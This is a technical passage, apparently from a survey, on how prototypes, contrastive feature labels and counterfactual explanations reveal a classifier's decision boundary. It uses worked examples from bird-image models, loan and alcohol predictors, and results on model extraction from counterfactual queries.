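The first three conditions used the same number of images, so the advantage of including criticisms over showing prototypes alone didn't come from showing more images. But with four participants and standard deviations this large, a difference of 12.5 points could easily be due to chance. The difference between prototypes and random images is larger, but it comes from the same four people. Another NIPS reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well as those MMD-critic selected.

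Even if the result held up in a larger study, it would show only that criticisms help people sort pictures of animals into breeds. The participants were learning the groups in the data and never had to predict a trained classifier's answers or mistakes. One participant did say that criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features among the prototypes, and a person looking for a boundary would need that kind of help.

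### Classifiers built on prototypes

The objection that prototypes are independent of the model does not apply if the model itself works by comparing inputs with prototypes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes learning vector quantization, a nearest-prototype classifier that learns its prototypes, as one of the earliest such techniques. Comparing whole images makes little sense, since one part of an image may resemble one known image and another part a different one. ProtoPNet, a network from 2019, therefore compares parts of images.

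*Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a prototype-based image classifier works. A neural network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. The classifier measures how similar every region is to every prototype and keeps the best match for each prototype. It then adds up these similarities, using learned weights, to score each class. During training, each prototype moves to the nearest patch of a training image, so the explanation can show that image with a box around the matching part. For example, an explanation might show that the classifier labelled a bird a Parakeet Auklet because its beak resembles the beak in a training photograph.

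Training rewards a prototype for resembling patches from its own class and penalizes it for resembling patches from other classes. According to Wang and colleagues, together these push prototypes as far from the decision boundary as the data allow, producing what they call trivial prototypes.

When Wang and colleagues trained the network on five kinds of bird, several trivial prototypes for the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross showed the sea behind the bird. The two albatrosses share this feature, so it helps to tell either of them from a blackbird but not to tell them apart.

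Their remedy is based on the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points closest to it. They add a term to the training objective that, for every two classes, favours making the least similar pair of prototypes more alike. This draws the prototypes of different classes together, towards the boundary between them. Wang and colleagues call the resulting prototypes support prototypes, and their final model, ST-ProtoPNet, uses both kinds. In the five-bird experiment, the support prototypes showed only parts of the bird, such as the head and belly.

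Using the same underlying network for every model, the original ProtoPNet correctly classified 77.6% of cropped photographs of 200 bird species. A version with only trivial prototypes, improved in other respects, reached 81.2%, one with only support prototypes reached 81.8%, and the combined model reached 83.2%. Because two models together often beat one, Wang and colleagues also paired models of the same kind. Two sets of trivial prototypes scored 81.8%, and two sets of support prototypes scored 82.4%. Mixing the two kinds therefore added only about one point, but the gain was similar with the five other networks they tried.

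How much less support prototypes respond to the background than trivial ones depends on the measure. The average response outside the bird was 34.5% as strong as the response on it for trivial prototypes, and 28.7% as strong for support prototypes. But the share of the total response that fell on the bird barely differed, at 63.1% for trivial prototypes and 63.9% for support prototypes. These figures are not enough to conclude that moving prototypes towards the boundary removes the reliance on shared features.

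Support prototypes of different classes are also not very close to each other. The average cosine distance between prototypes of different classes, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles, was 0.73 for support prototypes and 1.00 for trivial ones. These distances are measured in the network's internal representation. Seeing the heads of two albatrosses side by side gives a viewer a useful hint about what the network has to distinguish, but the heads are not a boundary pair. They come from different photographs and differ in many ways at once, so the viewer can't tell which difference would change the classification.

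### Labels written from the strongest activations

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also rely on typical examples, and have recently begun to measure what these examples leave out. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active on any given input. One feature might respond to mathematical terms and another to misspelled words. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the usual number of features between 16,384 and 262,144, too many for people to read through. So one language model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it. Another, the scorer, uses the label to predict which other texts will activate the feature.

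A feature with a threshold is in effect a yes-or-no classifier. If "typical" means highest-scoring, its typical examples are the texts that activate it most strongly. Texts that barely activate it lie just inside its boundary, but explainers usually receive only the strongest examples.

Labels written this way can be too broad or too narrow. If the strongest images for a feature all show zebras, the label "animals" fits them all, even if horses don't activate the feature. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes studies that ask people to rate a label against only the strongest inputs, because such ratings can't show whether everything matching the label activates the feature or whether the label also covers weaker activations.

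In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) included weak activations and near misses in their test. They took 512 features from one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, a language model, and had an explainer label each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most strongly in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A scorer then judged 40 new passages for each feature. Twenty activated the feature, with strengths spread as evenly as possible from weak to strong. Ten didn't activate it at all, and ten were near misses that stayed below the threshold.

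Using these labels, the scorer recognized 71% of the activating passages and rejected 91% of the rest. It recognized only 37% of the passages in the weakest quarter of the activation range. So a label that describes the strong cases well misses most of the cases just inside the boundary.

The figure may also be low because a feature responds weakly to passages that have little to do with its main theme. In that case, no short label would cover them, whatever examples the explainer had seen. Testing labels written from a mixture of passages that draw strong and weak responses would have helped to separate the two explanations, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not do this.

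They did test what happens when the examples are even more uniform. The main subject of their paper is a language model that writes new text to activate a chosen feature as strongly as possible. Labels based on 16 of these artificial passages led the scorer to recognize only 38% of activating passages, while it rejected 99% of the others. For one feature, the artificial passages all reported an analysis that had identified dozens of known compounds, and the explainer produced a label about exactly that. Passages from real documents led to a much broader label about scientific findings, which predicted the feature far better. Picking the 16 most varied artificial passages instead of the 16 strongest barely helped. (The comparison somewhat favours real text, because the real passages were longer and the test passages were real too.)

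The exact percentages depend on the test's setup. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. For one scoring method on a small language model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues repeated their test on a second draw of passages, the average score only fell from 0.81 to 0.80. But they used the same language model as explainer and scorer, so any bias it has would affect both the explanations and the scores.

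If strong examples make poor labels, an obvious remedy is to add inputs that don't activate the feature. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a benchmark for features in image models, includes explanations that combine the strongest images with the weakest ones. The weakest images correspond to the typical "no" inputs in the previous section, and may have nothing in common with the strongest. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) instead pairs each strong image with one that looks similar but activates the unit only weakly. The explainer then has to describe what is present in the strong images but absent from the similar ones. If both groups show a bird over the sea, neither "bird" nor "sea" is an adequate label.

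## How a counterfactual separates shared features from decisive ones

A counterfactual shares most of its features with the input being explained, but the classifier puts it in a different class. The shared features therefore occur in both classes, and whatever changed the classification must be among the features that differ. Researchers find counterfactuals by retrieving a real example of another class, optimizing a changed version of the input, or copying parts of one image into another, and the choice of method affects which features look decisive.

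### Retrieving a real example

The nearest unlike neighbour of an input is the closest data point with a different class. *DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) finds it with the counterfactual formula from the first section, using straight-line distance and considering only real data points.

*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving, and compares two possible counterfactuals for the same man.

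| Feature | Man being explained | First counterfactual | Second counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Duration of drinking | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Sex | male | male | female |
| Stomach | empty | empty | full |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Prediction | over | under | under |

*A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) uses the terms "match features" for the rows that are the same in both cases and "difference features" for the rows that differ. In the first counterfactual, only the duration differs. So an 80 kg man who has drunk six units on an empty stomach can be over or under the limit, and the extra half hour made the difference here. The second counterfactual has four difference features, and a viewer can't tell which of them mattered. One of them, the extra half unit of alcohol, presumably worked against the change in prediction.

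Neighbours as close as the first one are rare. Keane and Smyth compared pairs of data points from different classes in 20 well-known datasets. In nearly all of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in two features or fewer. They counted two values as different unless they were exactly equal, which is strict for a measurement like weight, but the share typically stayed very low when they treated values within 1% of each other as equal. (These are shares of all pairs. An input needs only one good neighbour, so the share of inputs that have one could be much higher.)

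To reduce the number of differences, DisCERN copies the neighbour's values into the original input one feature at a time, starting with the features that an attribution method ranks as most important, and stops as soon as the class changes. If the classifier puts the neighbour in another class, the change must happen at some point, because copying every value turns the input into the neighbour.

If DisCERN used the second counterfactual as the neighbour for the man in the table, copying the duration first would probably change the prediction, and the explanation would omit the other three differences. But if it copied the units first and then the duration, the explanation would include both, because DisCERN doesn't check afterwards whether an earlier copy was necessary.

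### Optimizing a changed input

The second method constructs a new input instead of looking for an existing one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find this input by solving

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

$f(x')$ is the model's score for the changed input, and $y'$ is the target score. The first term grows as the score moves away from the target, and the second grows as the changed input moves away from the original. The number $\lambda$ sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance from the original. The model stays fixed. Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, then increase $\lambda$ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target. They start from several random inputs because a search can get stuck at a poor solution.

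Their suggested distance is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data. A change therefore costs less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them first, also tends to concentrate the change in a few features.

The loan applicant from the first section earns 40 and owes 25. The score is income minus debt minus 35, so the applicant scores −20 and needs 0. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 20 for income and 10 for debt. Adding one unit of income then adds 1/20 to the distance, and removing one unit of debt adds 1/10, but each raises the score by the same amount. The method therefore changes only income. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it stops at an income of 57.5, because beyond that the added distance outweighs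 the gain in score. With $\lambda = 1$ it reaches 59.975, and as $\lambda$ grows the income approaches 60.

The nearest approved point by straight-line distance was an income of 50 with a debt of 15. That counterfactual changes both features, although changing either one alone would have been enough. So for the same model and applicant, whether the explanation includes a change in debt depends on the distance measure.

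Wachter and colleagues saw this happen with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would lower one student's predicted grade from slightly above average to average. With squared straight-line distance, the student's grade average fell from 3.1 to 1.5 and the exam score barely moved. With the weighted distance above, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell from 39 to 34. Both counterfactuals are valid, but a reader who saw only the second might conclude that the network ignores earlier grades, which the first shows is false.

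In the same experiment, the counterfactuals found with the weighted distance changed only the exam score for the three white students, but for the two black students they also changed race to white. This shows that the network's predictions depended on race, which a list of typical students and their predicted grades could not have shown.

### Swapping regions between two images

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses two photographs: the query image $I$, whose classification is being explained, and a distractor image $I'$, which the network puts in the foil class. The method looks for the smallest number of regions that, when copied from the distractor into the query, change the network's prediction to the foil class. It takes the changes from a second photograph because optimizing a photograph's pixels directly rarely produces a change that a person can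 interpret.

The first part of the network, $f$, turns each image into a grid of cells, with a list of numbers describing each cell. The second part, $g$, turns the grid into a score for each class. The method makes its changes between the two parts:

$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I').$$

The vector $a$ contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells, so any of them can go into any position in the query. The operation $\circ$ multiplies each cell by its 0 or 1.

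There are too many combinations of swaps to try them all, so Goyal and colleagues search greedily.

1. Replace one cell of the query with one cell of the distractor and record the probability that $g$ gives to the foil class.
2. Do this for every pair of cells. In the experiments with birds, each grid had 7 × 7 cells, so there were 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs.
3. Keep the swap that raises the foil class's probability the most.
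4. Repeat the search, leaving out swaps already made, until the foil class scores higher than the original class.

They also tried a faster version that replaces the exhaustive search with gradient-based optimization. It found the same solution about 80% of the time.

The main example is a photograph of a crested auklet, with the red-faced cormorant as the foil class. An ordinary attribution method, which highlights the regions that contributed to the answer "crested auklet", might pick out the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak. But the cormorant shares many of these features. The swapping method highlights the beak in both photographs, because giving the auklet a beak like the cormorant's moves the network furthest towards "cormorant".

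The best single swap usually isn't enough to change the network's answer. For the bird photographs, changing it took 7.4 swaps on average when Goyal and colleagues chose the foil class at random, and 5.3 when they chose a similar species. It took 2.67 for handwritten digits and 1.46 for characters from a Sanskrit script. By the definition used here, a feature is decisive only if changing it alone moves the input into the foil class. The first region the method highlights is the most discriminative one, but often only the whole group of swaps is decisive. Even that group may contain an unnecessary swap, because the greedy search never undoes one.

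The method finds the right region when the right answer is known. Goyal and colleagues tested it on images with nine cells, only one of which contained a shape, and trained a network to name the shape. When they asked why the answer was one shape and not another, such as "circle" and not "square", the method highlighted the cell containing the shape every time.

Swapping regions is harder with bird photographs. Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, object that it requires two images with closely matching viewpoint, pose and scene. The method can place a cell anywhere in the grid, so their description of it as replacing a region with the same region of another image isn't quite right. But this freedom causes another problem, because the method can replace a wing with a head.

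Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Making Heads or Tails* that the two regions swapped by Goyal and colleagues' method contained the same body part only 8.3% of the time. Goyal and colleagues had reported 20% in their own test, which chose the images differently. If replacing a wing with a head changes the network's prediction to "cormorant", the swap is valid but doesn't show a viewer how the two species' heads or wings differ.

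Vandenhende and colleagues therefore added a second network that checks whether two cells show the same kind of part, and made the search favour swaps between matching cells. This raised the share of matching parts to 22%, but also raised the average number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8. When the method could also choose cells from several distractor images, the average fell to 3.9 swaps and 35.3% of the parts matched, so most swaps still involved parts that didn't match.

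Gulshad and Smeulders describe the change in words instead of swapping regions between images. They alter a photograph slightly until the classifier assigns it to another class, then check which of its predicted attributes have changed. When the classifier's answer changes from cardinal to pine grosbeak, "crested head" and "red beak" become "plain head" and "black beak". This is easier to understand than a pair of highlighted patches. However, a separate model predicts the attributes, so the words describe how that model's output changed, not necessarily why the classifier's answer did.

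### How the foil class changes the answer

Goyal and colleagues checked how much their explanations depend on the comparison. When they changed only the distractor image and kept the query image and foil class fixed, the most discriminative cell in the query image was the same 78% of the time. When they changed the foil class, it was the same 42% of the time.

Changing the foil class also changes the distractor image, so the 42% should be compared with 78%, not 100%. The remaining 36-point drop comes from the change of class. A beak that separates an auklet from a cormorant may not separate it from another seabird with a similar beak, so which features are decisive depends partly on the comparison. But two random picks from 49 cells would agree only about 2% of the time, so some regions seem to separate a bird from many other species, even allowing for the fact that nearly all the highlighted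 cells lie on the bird.

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, build the comparison into a heatmap. If someone asks why a picture shows a truck, an attribution method might highlight the wheels, the hood, the headlights and the flatbed. If they ask why it isn't a car, only the flatbed is a good answer. SCOUT computes one map for the predicted class $y^*$, one for the foil class $y^c$ and one for the network's confidence $s$, and multiplies them location by location:

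$$d = a(h_{y^*}) \cdot \bar{a}(h_{y^c}) \cdot a(s).$$

The function $a$ measures how much each location contributes to a score, and $\bar{a}$ is large where that contribution is small. The combined heatmap is high only at locations that support the predicted class, give little support to the foil class and make the network confident. The confidence map is included because the first two maps tend to cover most of the object when the classes look alike. Repeating the process with an image from the foil class and the two classes swapped produces a second heatmap to show beside the first.

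One example compares the Laysan albatross with the sooty albatross, the two birds whose prototypes in the previous section sometimes showed the sea behind them. SCOUT highlights the throat and the bill. The Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while the sooty albatross has a black throat and bill.

SCOUT needs no search, so it is faster than swapping regions. On one network it processed 26.5 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the method of Goyal and colleagues. Wang and Vasconcelos also found that SCOUT's regions more often contained body parts that differ between the two species. With randomly chosen foil classes, SCOUT's precision was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the Goyal method. With similar ones, it was 0.64, compared with 0.56.

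These figures measure whether an explanation matches how the birds differ, but a network may distinguish two species by something else. More importantly, SCOUT never tests whether making the change would alter the network's classification. Goyal and colleagues do, so their finished series of swaps is known to change the classification, at least when the swaps are made inside the network. SCOUT's advantage in precision may not be robust either. When Vandenhende and colleagues compared the two methods on a different network, SCOUT's paired regions showed the same body part 4.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for a single swap.

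### What is present and what is absent

A feature can also be decisive by being absent. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrow two terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is a feature whose presence is enough to justify the classification, and a pertinent negative is one that must be absent. For example, cough, cold and fever are shared features of flu and pneumonia, but a patient who has them without chills or coughing up sputum probably has flu.

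For a handwritten 3, Dhurandhar and colleagues' method finds that adding a short horizontal line at the top would make the network answer 5. This missing line is the pertinent negative, which the method finds by searching for a small addition that changes the answer but keeps the image similar to real digits. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual. In Dhurandhar and colleagues' version, however, the counterfactual can only add to the image. The swapping method can also remove parts of it, and for one 3 it replaced the upper curve with the horizontal stroke of a 5.

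Pertinent positives are easier to misread. The method finds a small part of the 3 that the network still classifies as a 3 when the rest of the image is black. But a black background also lacks the line at the top. Similarly, a cough, a cold and a fever are enough to diagnose flu only if the patient has no chills or sputum. Pertinent positives can therefore all be features that the foil class shares.

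In Dhurandhar and colleagues' method, the foil class is whichever one is easiest to reach. They applied it to a network that rated invoices as low, medium or high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, high risk was closer than low risk, so the explanation was that the vendor wasn't on any list of forbidden parties. This explains why the invoice wasn't rated high risk. Someone who wanted to know why it wasn't rated low risk would have needed a different explanation.

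They also suggest that pertinent negatives are most useful for similar classes, such as flu and pneumonia. A microwave lacks so many features of an airplane that listing them would overwhelm the user.

### What follows when the answer changes

Suppose a classifier puts an input in one class and its counterfactual in another. Two conclusions follow.

- Changing the features that differ, all together and to these particular values, was enough to change the answer while the others kept their values.
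- The values that stayed the same are compatible with both classes, because the classifier has now put an input with those values in each.

A counterfactual shows that the changed features, taken together, were enough to change the classifier's answer. If no part of the change would have been enough, each changed feature was necessary for this change to work. But we can't infer that this was the only way to change the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes the same inference in research on the internals of language models. Researchers replace a component, see the output change and call the component *the* mechanism behind a behaviour, although replacing other components might have worked just as well.

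The second conclusion is easy to overstate. In the first alcohol example, the prediction changed from over to under while the number of units stayed at six, but this does not mean that the amount a person drinks is irrelevant. The classifier may require a feature that both classes share, as with the typical examples.

### When the rule is "A and B"

In an earlier section, the model answered yes whenever $x_2 \ge 4$, but six typical examples also fitted the rule "yes if $x_1 \ge 4$ and $x_2 \ge 4$". Let A be the condition $x_1 \ge 4$ and B the condition $x_2 \ge 4$. The six examples alone don't show whether the model follows "A and B" or "B only".

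The typical yes input (5, 8) meets both conditions. Lowering $x_2$ until the answer changes gives a counterfactual such as (5, 3.9), where A still holds but B does not. The answer would change this way under either rule, so the counterfactual can't distinguish them. If the rule is "A and B", it would be wrong to conclude that A is irrelevant because it stayed the same.

| Input | A holds | B holds | "A and B" | "B only" |
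|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 8), the starting point | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (5, 3.9), changes B alone | yes | no | no | no |
| (3, 8), changes A alone | no | yes | no | yes |
| (3, 3.9), changes both | no | no | no | no |

A second probe that changes only A shows which rule the model uses. If the model still returns yes for (3, 8), the rule can't be "A and B", and if it returns no, the rule can't be "B only". But the probe has to change $x_1$ enough. If the longer rule required only $x_1 \ge 2$, the model would still return yes for (3, 8), and $x_1$ would wrongly seem not to matter.

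Suppose the input is (5, 3.9), which gets a no. Raising $x_2$ changes the answer to yes, so B looks decisive. Lowering $x_1$ from the original input leads to (3, 3.9), which gets a no under both rules and so can't distinguish them. The second probe therefore has to start from the counterfactual, where B holds.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same asymmetry in experiments on language models. Activation patching runs a model on one prompt while replacing some of its internal activations with those from another. If a component needs two intact inputs, spoiling either one changes the output, so single replacements reveal both, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also points out. But if both inputs start out spoiled, repairing just one has no effect, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters.

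Under a rule of the form "A or B", however, removing one condition when both hold doesn't change the result, because the other is still enough. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases where disabling one part of a language model causes a backup part to compensate. In one study, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the original part appeared to have much less influence than it really had.

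Patching between two prompts detects only what differs between them. Comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden can reveal the parts of the model that process which leader is named, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need those.

Formal work on explanation describes what a complete set of such probes would establish. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of features whose change can alter the answer while the rest stay fixed. "Smallest" means that no smaller part of the set would do. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of features that guarantees the present answer whatever happens to the others. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the sufficient explanations are exactly the smallest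 sets that include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation.

At (5, 8), the rule "B only" has one contrastive explanation, $\{x_2\}$, so its only sufficient explanation is also $\{x_2\}$. The rule "A and B" has two contrastive explanations, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$, so its only sufficient explanation is $\{x_1, x_2\}$. The first counterfactual identified $\{x_2\}$, which is a contrastive explanation under both rules. The second probe tests whether $\{x_1\}$ is also a contrastive explanation.

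Even a complete list of explanations can leave out a feature that matters. Ignatiev and colleagues use a rule that answers yes if A and B both hold, or if C holds. When only A holds, the answer is no. Adding either B or C changes the answer, but removing A does not, so A is in neither contrastive explanation. A isn't in the sufficient explanation either, because the absence of B and C guarantees a no. But A still matters, because without it, adding B would not change the answer.

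Ignatiev and colleagues therefore give each counterfactual a support, a set of unchanged features that must keep their values to guarantee the new answer. Adding B guarantees the new answer as long as A keeps its value, so its support is A. Adding C needs no support, because C is enough whatever the values of A and B. The researchers compute supports for decision-tree ensembles and neural networks with solvers that have access to the whole model. Someone who can only submit inputs and see answers would have to test combinations of features, and a grid of 49 image cells contains 1,176 pairs.

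## How much of the boundary a counterfactual reveals

One way to measure how much an example reveals about a classifier is to try to rebuild the classifier's rule from it. The example reveals the whole boundary only when exactly one rule fits it. Security researchers have studied this kind of rebuilding, which they call model extraction, in detail because it lets someone copy a company's classifier from its answers. They usually measure success by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree.

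The most precise results are for linear classifiers, whose boundary is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more. Otto and colleagues calculated how much of this boundary each of three kinds of query reveals.

### Three kinds of query

A label query, called a "factual query" in the first section, is a request for an input's class. A typical example shown with its class gives the same information as the answer to such a query. A counterfactual query takes an input and returns the exact nearest input of the other class, using a distance measure that everyone knows.

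In the earlier example with four candidate rules, the model output yes whenever $x_2 \ge 4$. A label query for (5, 8) returns yes. With straight-line distance, a counterfactual query for (5, 8) returns (5, 4), the nearest point on the boundary.

A counterfactual on the boundary is fragile because even a tiny change can move it back to the original class. A robust counterfactual query therefore returns the nearest point for which every point within a fixed radius belongs to the other class. With a radius of 1, the robust counterfactual of (5, 8) is (5, 3).

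### Inputs whose class is already settled

After a few queries, the class of some inputs can be inferred without querying them. An input's class is settled if every linear rule that fits the answers so far assigns it the same class. This criterion extends the earlier idea of a closure to examples of both classes.

Take the six typical examples from before, with yes inputs around (5, 8) and no inputs around (5, 2). Everything between two yes inputs is a yes, but the settled region extends further than that. The point (5, 9) lies on the line that runs from the no input (5, 2) through the yes input (5, 8) and onwards. A straight boundary can cross this line only once, and it must do so between the two examples, so everything beyond (5, 8) is a yes. Otto and colleagues proved that the settled yes inputs are exactly the points

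$$x = \sum_{i \in \text{yes}} u_i x_i - \sum_{i \in \text{no}} u_i x_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_{i \in \text{yes}} u_i - \sum_{i \in \text{no}} u_i = 1 \quad\text{and all } u_i \ge 0.$$

For (5, 9), the weights are 7/6 on (5, 8) and 1/6 on (5, 2). A computer can quickly check whether such weights exist for any given point. No such weights exist for (6, 9), although all four candidate rules accept it. The rule $x_2 - 15x_1 \ge -70$ also fits the six examples but rejects (6, 9).

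The answer to a counterfactual query shows that the boundary passes through the returned point, and that every input closer to the starting point than the returned point has the starting point's class. So the answer (5, 4) gives the class of every point inside a disc of radius 4 around (5, 8). The radius is the starting point's margin, which prototypes normally don't come with.

### Why one counterfactual can be enough

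The boundary has to touch the disc at its lowest point, (5, 4), without entering it. The only straight line that does this is the horizontal line $x_2 = 4$, so the single counterfactual determines how the classifier labels every input on the plane.

For straight-line distance, the general recipe is short. If $x'$ is the nearest counterfactual of $x$, the boundary consists of all points $z$ with

$$(x' - x)\cdot z = (x' - x)\cdot x'.$$

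The loan applicant from the first section had an income of 40 and a debt of 25, and the nearest approved point was an income of 50 and a debt of 15. The difference is (10, −10), so the recipe gives income − debt = 35, which is the lender's rule. The recipe would work just as well with a thousand features.

Otto and colleagues proved that one counterfactual is enough to determine a flat boundary if the distance is differentiable. With such a distance, the set of points within a given distance of an input has no corners or edges, so only one flat surface can touch it at any point without entering it. City-block distance, which adds up the changes in each feature, is not differentiable. The points within 4 city-block units of (5, 8) form a diamond with a corner at (5, 4), and many lines can touch that corner without entering the diamond.

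The four candidate rules show the difference. Each would return its own nearest boundary point from (5, 8).

| Rule | Nearest by straight-line distance | Nearest by city-block distance |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2 \ge 4$ (the model) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| $x_1 \ge 4$ | (4, 8) | (4, 8) |
| $x_2 \ge 7$ | (5, 7) | (5, 7) |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$ | (3, 6) | any point on the segment from (5, 4) to (1, 8) |

With straight-line distance, the counterfactual (5, 4) is consistent with only the model's rule. With city-block distance, it is also consistent with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$. If the viewer considers every straight line a possible boundary under city-block distance, any line through (5, 4) that tilts by 45 degrees or less remains possible, and the viewer can't determine the class of points in half the plane.

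A second counterfactual query, from (2, 8), returns (2, 4). The rule $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$ would have returned a point only one unit away, such as (2, 7). The boundary must now pass through both (5, 4) and (2, 4), and only $x_2 = 4$ does. A query from (5, 9) would not have helped, because it returns (5, 4) again.

In general, $p$ well-spread boundary points determine the boundary when there are $p$ features, just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane. The procedure Otto and colleagues propose uses one query to find the direction in which the counterfactuals move. It then queries $p$ starting points whose counterfactuals can't coincide, for a total of $p + 1$ queries. This is an upper bound, and a lucky choice can require fewer, as in the example above, where two were enough.

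Counterfactuals found with city-block distance tend to change few features, so each one reveals less about the boundary. In the previous section, the weighted version of this distance gave the loan applicant a counterfactual that changed only income, raising it to 60. A lender that ignores debt could produce this result, but so could one that counts each unit of debt twice as heavily as a unit of income.

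### Robust counterfactuals and label queries

A robust counterfactual lies a fixed distance beyond the boundary. Otto and colleagues' formula for locating the boundary adds or subtracts that distance, depending on the class of the starting point. Their procedure therefore pairs every robust counterfactual query with a label query, which doubles the number of queries.

With a differentiable distance, this extra protection is weak. Anyone who knows that the radius is 1 and sees (5, 3) returned for (5, 8) can place the boundary at $x_2 = 4$ without asking for a label, because the two points must lie on opposite sides of it. Hiding the radius would help more, since the boundary could then be at any height between 3 and 8. But a second query from (5, 0) would return (5, 5), and the boundary lies halfway between (5, 3) and (5, 5).

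Someone who can only query a classifier for labels can also locate a linear boundary, but only step by step. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how a spammer could locate a spam filter's boundary this way.

1. Start with one input from each class and change the features of one to match the other, one at a time, until the answer changes. The last feature changed must have some weight.
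2. Search along that feature by repeated halving. Between (5, 8) and (5, 2), the label of (5, 5) is yes, that of (5, 3.5) is no and that of (5, 4.25) is yes. Ten such queries shrink the uncertainty from 6 units to about 0.006.
3. Step one unit into the no side, to about (5, 3), and change each other feature until the answer changes. Under $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$, raising $x_1$ by about 1 would do it. Under the model, no change in $x_1$ does, so after a large enough change the method sets its weight to zero.

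This finds every weight to within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$, and the number of queries per feature grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the weights have a known, limited number of digits, enough queries recover them exactly. The method needs features that can take intermediate values. For features that can only be present or absent, Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a feature can ever change the answer is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

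| Query | Distance | Queries needed | Boundary recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | none | grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for each feature | approximately |
| Counterfactual | differentiable | 1 | exactly |
| Counterfactual | not differentiable | up to $p + 1$ | exactly |
| Robust counterfactual | differentiable | 1, plus 1 label query | exactly |
| Robust counterfactual | not differentiable | up to $p + 1$, plus $p + 1$ label queries | exactly |

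The table gives only the boundary. Someone with an ordinary counterfactual also needs a label to find out which side is the yes side, unless the counterfactual came with the starting point's class.

Label queries are this efficient only if the learner can make up inputs. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare making up inputs with choosing them from a fixed pool. For a straight boundary in two dimensions, a learner confined to a pool needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, as it would with random examples. In the earlier example of a thousand inputs on a circle, such a learner may have to check nearly all of them to find the only no. A learner who can also ask about points far outside the circle will find a no quickly, because the no side covers almost half of all directions there.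 The learner can then locate the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a yes and a no. However, made-up inputs may not resemble anything a person would recognize.

### Closeness and the guarantee of minimality

Suppose someone shows the boundary pair (5, 4.1) and (5, 3.9), labeled yes and no respectively, without saying that either point is the nearest to anything. The pair rules out $x_1 \ge 4$ and $x_2 \ge 7$, but $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$ is still possible because the sums are 9.1 and 8.9. The pair shows where the boundary passes but not how it tilts. A second pair, (2, 4.1) and (2, 3.9), labeled the same way, rules out $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$ and limits the tilt to less than four degrees.

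A counterfactual is informative because it is close to the boundary and because we are guaranteed that no closer input gets the other classification. Calling an example a counterfactual doesn't give it either property. If we can choose only from the typical examples, the nearest one to (5, 8) classified "no" is about 5.9 units away, and it rules out no more possible boundaries than it did as a typical example.

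*Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a learner gains from knowing that an example is the nearest of its class. The learner can discard every rule under which a nearer one would exist, and so needs only one query to find a threshold between 0 and 1. If the example is only guaranteed to be within a distance the learner chose, the number of queries grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as it does with labels alone.

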